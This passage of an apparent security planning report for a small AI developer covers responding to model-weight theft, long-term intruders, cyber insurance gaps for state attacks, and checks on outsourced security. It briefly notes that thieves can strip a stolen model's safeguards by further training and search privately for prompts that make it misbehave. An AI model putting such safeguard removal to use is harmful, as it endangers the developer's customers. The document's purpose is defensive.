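| Take the product offline | A founder |
| Inform customers, police or the press | A founder, with a lawyer's advice |

Each person needs a deputy. The engineers should be free to interrupt the cluster without waiting for approval, because losing some computing time to a needless interruption is better than risking the loss of the whole model through delay.

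The plan also lists phone numbers for the investigators on retainer, a lawyer, the insurer, the cloud provider and the FBI's local coordinator. Everyone should use phones and accounts unconnected to Pellwood's systems. In CISA's 2023 exercise, staff at the agency being tested discussed the investigation through accounts that the red team controlled.

Next, the engineer blocks outbound traffic at the gateway. If data is visibly leaving, the engineer should do this before phoning anyone. The engineer also sets the key server to stop releasing the decryption key, and should disable suppliers' accounts using the one-page list. Gekker and colleagues add some steps for AI developers, such as cutting off customers' automated access to the model, pausing further training and returning to an earlier, known-safe copy.

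The machines should stay switched on, because their memory may hold the only trace of the intruder's software. Investigators can ask the cloud provider to copy the disks from outside the affected machines, although the memory of a machine in confidential mode will be harder to capture. In the 2023 exercise, the agency recorded network traffic on machines that the red team already controlled, so the team could see the recording and might have altered it. Staff also trusted file dates that the team had changed, and so got the order of events wrong. Pellwood should suspend all automatic deletion of logs and have one person write down every action and its time.

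Pellwood should notify the grid operators first, within hours, because an intruder might be using its updates to reach them. It should tell them what it knows, what it doesn't know and what they should disconnect. It should then notify its other customers in the order their contracts and risk require.

Legal deadlines for reporting a breach depend mostly on what the intruder took. Every US state has a law on notifying people when their personal data is stolen. European law generally gives companies 72 hours to tell the regulator about such a breach. A US law passed in 2022 will require critical infrastructure operators to report serious incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24, but CISA was still finalising the detailed rule in September 2026 (Geller, 2026, *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*). The theft of model weights alone may not trigger any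 of these duties, because a weight file usually isn't personal data. Pellwood's lawyer should write a one-page summary of the deadlines before a breach happens.

No step in the plan can recover stolen weights. Pellwood can cancel a stolen password because the password only works if Pellwood's systems accept it, but a stolen model never expires, and the thief can make more copies before a court issues an order. Gekker and colleagues point out that the thief can also remove the model's safeguards with a little extra training.

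Pellwood can still limit the damage after a theft. A thief with the weights can search in private for questions that make the model misbehave, then use them against Pellwood's customers if the company launches the same model. Pellwood should therefore retrain the model before launch, or at least withhold it from the grid operators. If the weights appear on a public website, Pellwood's lawyer can ask the site to remove them, which may slow their spread.

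The founders and engineers should rehearse the plan for two hours twice a year, using a model theft as the scenario. An unannounced phone call on a Saturday night also tests whether the person on call answers.

### An intruder who has been inside for months

If the evidence suggests that an intruder got in months ago, acting quickly can make things worse. Closing one stolen account alerts the intruder, and a careful intruder will have other accounts. CISA's red team kept several spare accounts for each role and used more than seven different tools, so finding one account or tool didn't expose the rest.

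To avoid alerting the intruder, the founders, engineers and investigators at Pellwood should meet in person or use new phones and laptops, and leave the intruder's access alone while they work out how far it extends. They should then remove all of it in one day by closing the accounts, changing every key and password, and rebuilding the affected machines from clean software rather than last month's backup, which could bring the intruder back.

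This approach is risky because the thief may keep stealing while the investigators watch. Pellwood should decide in advance to cut the connection at once if data is leaving the weights cluster or the intruder can reach the build server.

The company should also assume that the weights have been stolen unless it has good evidence otherwise. Even a connection limited to 10 kilobytes per second can carry 130 gigabytes in 150 days, enough for more than three compressed copies of Pellwood's model.

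An intruder with months of access could have done something worse than theft, such as altering training data or inserting code into an update. Pellwood should use a clean machine and source code it has checked to rebuild every update it has sent to the grid operators since the earliest date the intruder could have entered, then compare the results with what it shipped. Any unexplained difference is a reason to phone the operators immediately.

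### What cyber insurance leaves out

A typical cyber policy pays for investigators, lawyers, notices to the people affected and some of the income lost while systems are down. It may also pay claims from customers, up to a limit. Most policies don't cover the value of stolen trade secrets, which is hard to measure and impossible to restore. If a state copied Pellwood's model, the insurer might pay for the investigation but not for the model's lost value.

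Cyber insurance policies can also have a separate exclusion for attacks by states. Lloyd's of London, a large insurance market, has required one in its stand-alone cyber policies since March 2023. These policies must exclude at least the losses from state-backed attacks that significantly damage a country's security or its ability to function. Insurers may exclude more, and one of the market's model clauses excludes all state-backed cyber operations.

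| Event | Likely covered | Left with Pellwood |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals steal customers' documents | Investigation, notices and claims, up to the limit | The deductible and lost future sales |
| A state quietly copies the weights | Investigation and legal advice, unless the policy excludes all state-backed attacks | The value of the model |
| A state uses Pellwood's updates to cause a large blackout | Possibly nothing | Claims that could bankrupt the company |

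The minimum exclusion shouldn't affect a quiet theft, because that doesn't stop a country from functioning. It matters most for the blackout, the event Pellwood could least afford.

Deciding who carried out an attack can take a long time. Lloyd's requires policies to set out how the insurer and the customer will settle this. The market's first model clauses, from 2021, gave most weight to whether the government of the country where the affected computers were located had blamed another state. Revised versions from 2023 let both sides use any objectively reasonable evidence, which may include a government's official statement. The insurer has to prove that the exclusion applies.

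The drug company Merck's dispute with its insurers shows how much a policy's wording matters. In June 2017, the NotPetya malware cost Merck about $1.4 billion. The US government blamed Russia's military nearly eight months later, and some insurers refused to pay because their property policies excluded acts of war. A New Jersey appeals court ruled for Merck in 2023, finding that the old exclusion didn't cover this kind of cyberattack, and the remaining insurers settled in January 2024. Newer exclusions mention cyber operations, so Pellwood couldn't count on the same result.

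Pellwood should still buy a policy, mainly to cover attacks by criminals. Before signing, it should ask the broker for written answers about the three events in the table. It should also have the insurer approve its investigators in advance, since some policies won't pay for a firm the customer chose without the insurer's approval.

### Signs that outsourced security is failing

A company that has outsourced most of its security may not notice when that security gets worse, because the invoices and monthly reports keep arriving. Its engineers can check for the following signs of decline in about two hours a month.

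| Sign | Quick check |
|---|---|
| Alerts that nobody owns | Pick five alerts and ask who investigated each one and why they closed it |
| A provider that never phones | Set off a harmless alarm at night and time the call |
| Each side thinks the other is watching | Ask the provider to list in writing which systems it doesn't monitor |
| A supplier that nobody has tested | Switch off its access for an hour and see whether the instructions work |
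| Reports without fixes | Count the flaws that appear in two reports running |
| Logs that disappear too soon | Ask for a record from eleven months ago |

The third sign is easy to miss because everyone may be acting in good faith. The agency in CISA's 2023 exercise didn't monitor its DNS traffic because it believed its parent organisation was doing so. Pellwood could make the same mistake with its cloud provider, its monitoring provider and the company that filters its DNS.

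A long report isn't evidence of good work either. A provider's monthly summary can list 40,000 blocked attacks by counting automated scans from the internet, while the same three flaws have stayed open since spring. The open flaws may be Pellwood's fault, since two busy engineers can put off repairs. One founder should receive the list of overdue fixes each month and either make time for them or sign to accept the risk.

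If the monitoring provider fails the dummy-weight test, it should get a month to repair its alarms and then a second attempt. If it fails again, the contract should let Pellwood leave without a penalty.
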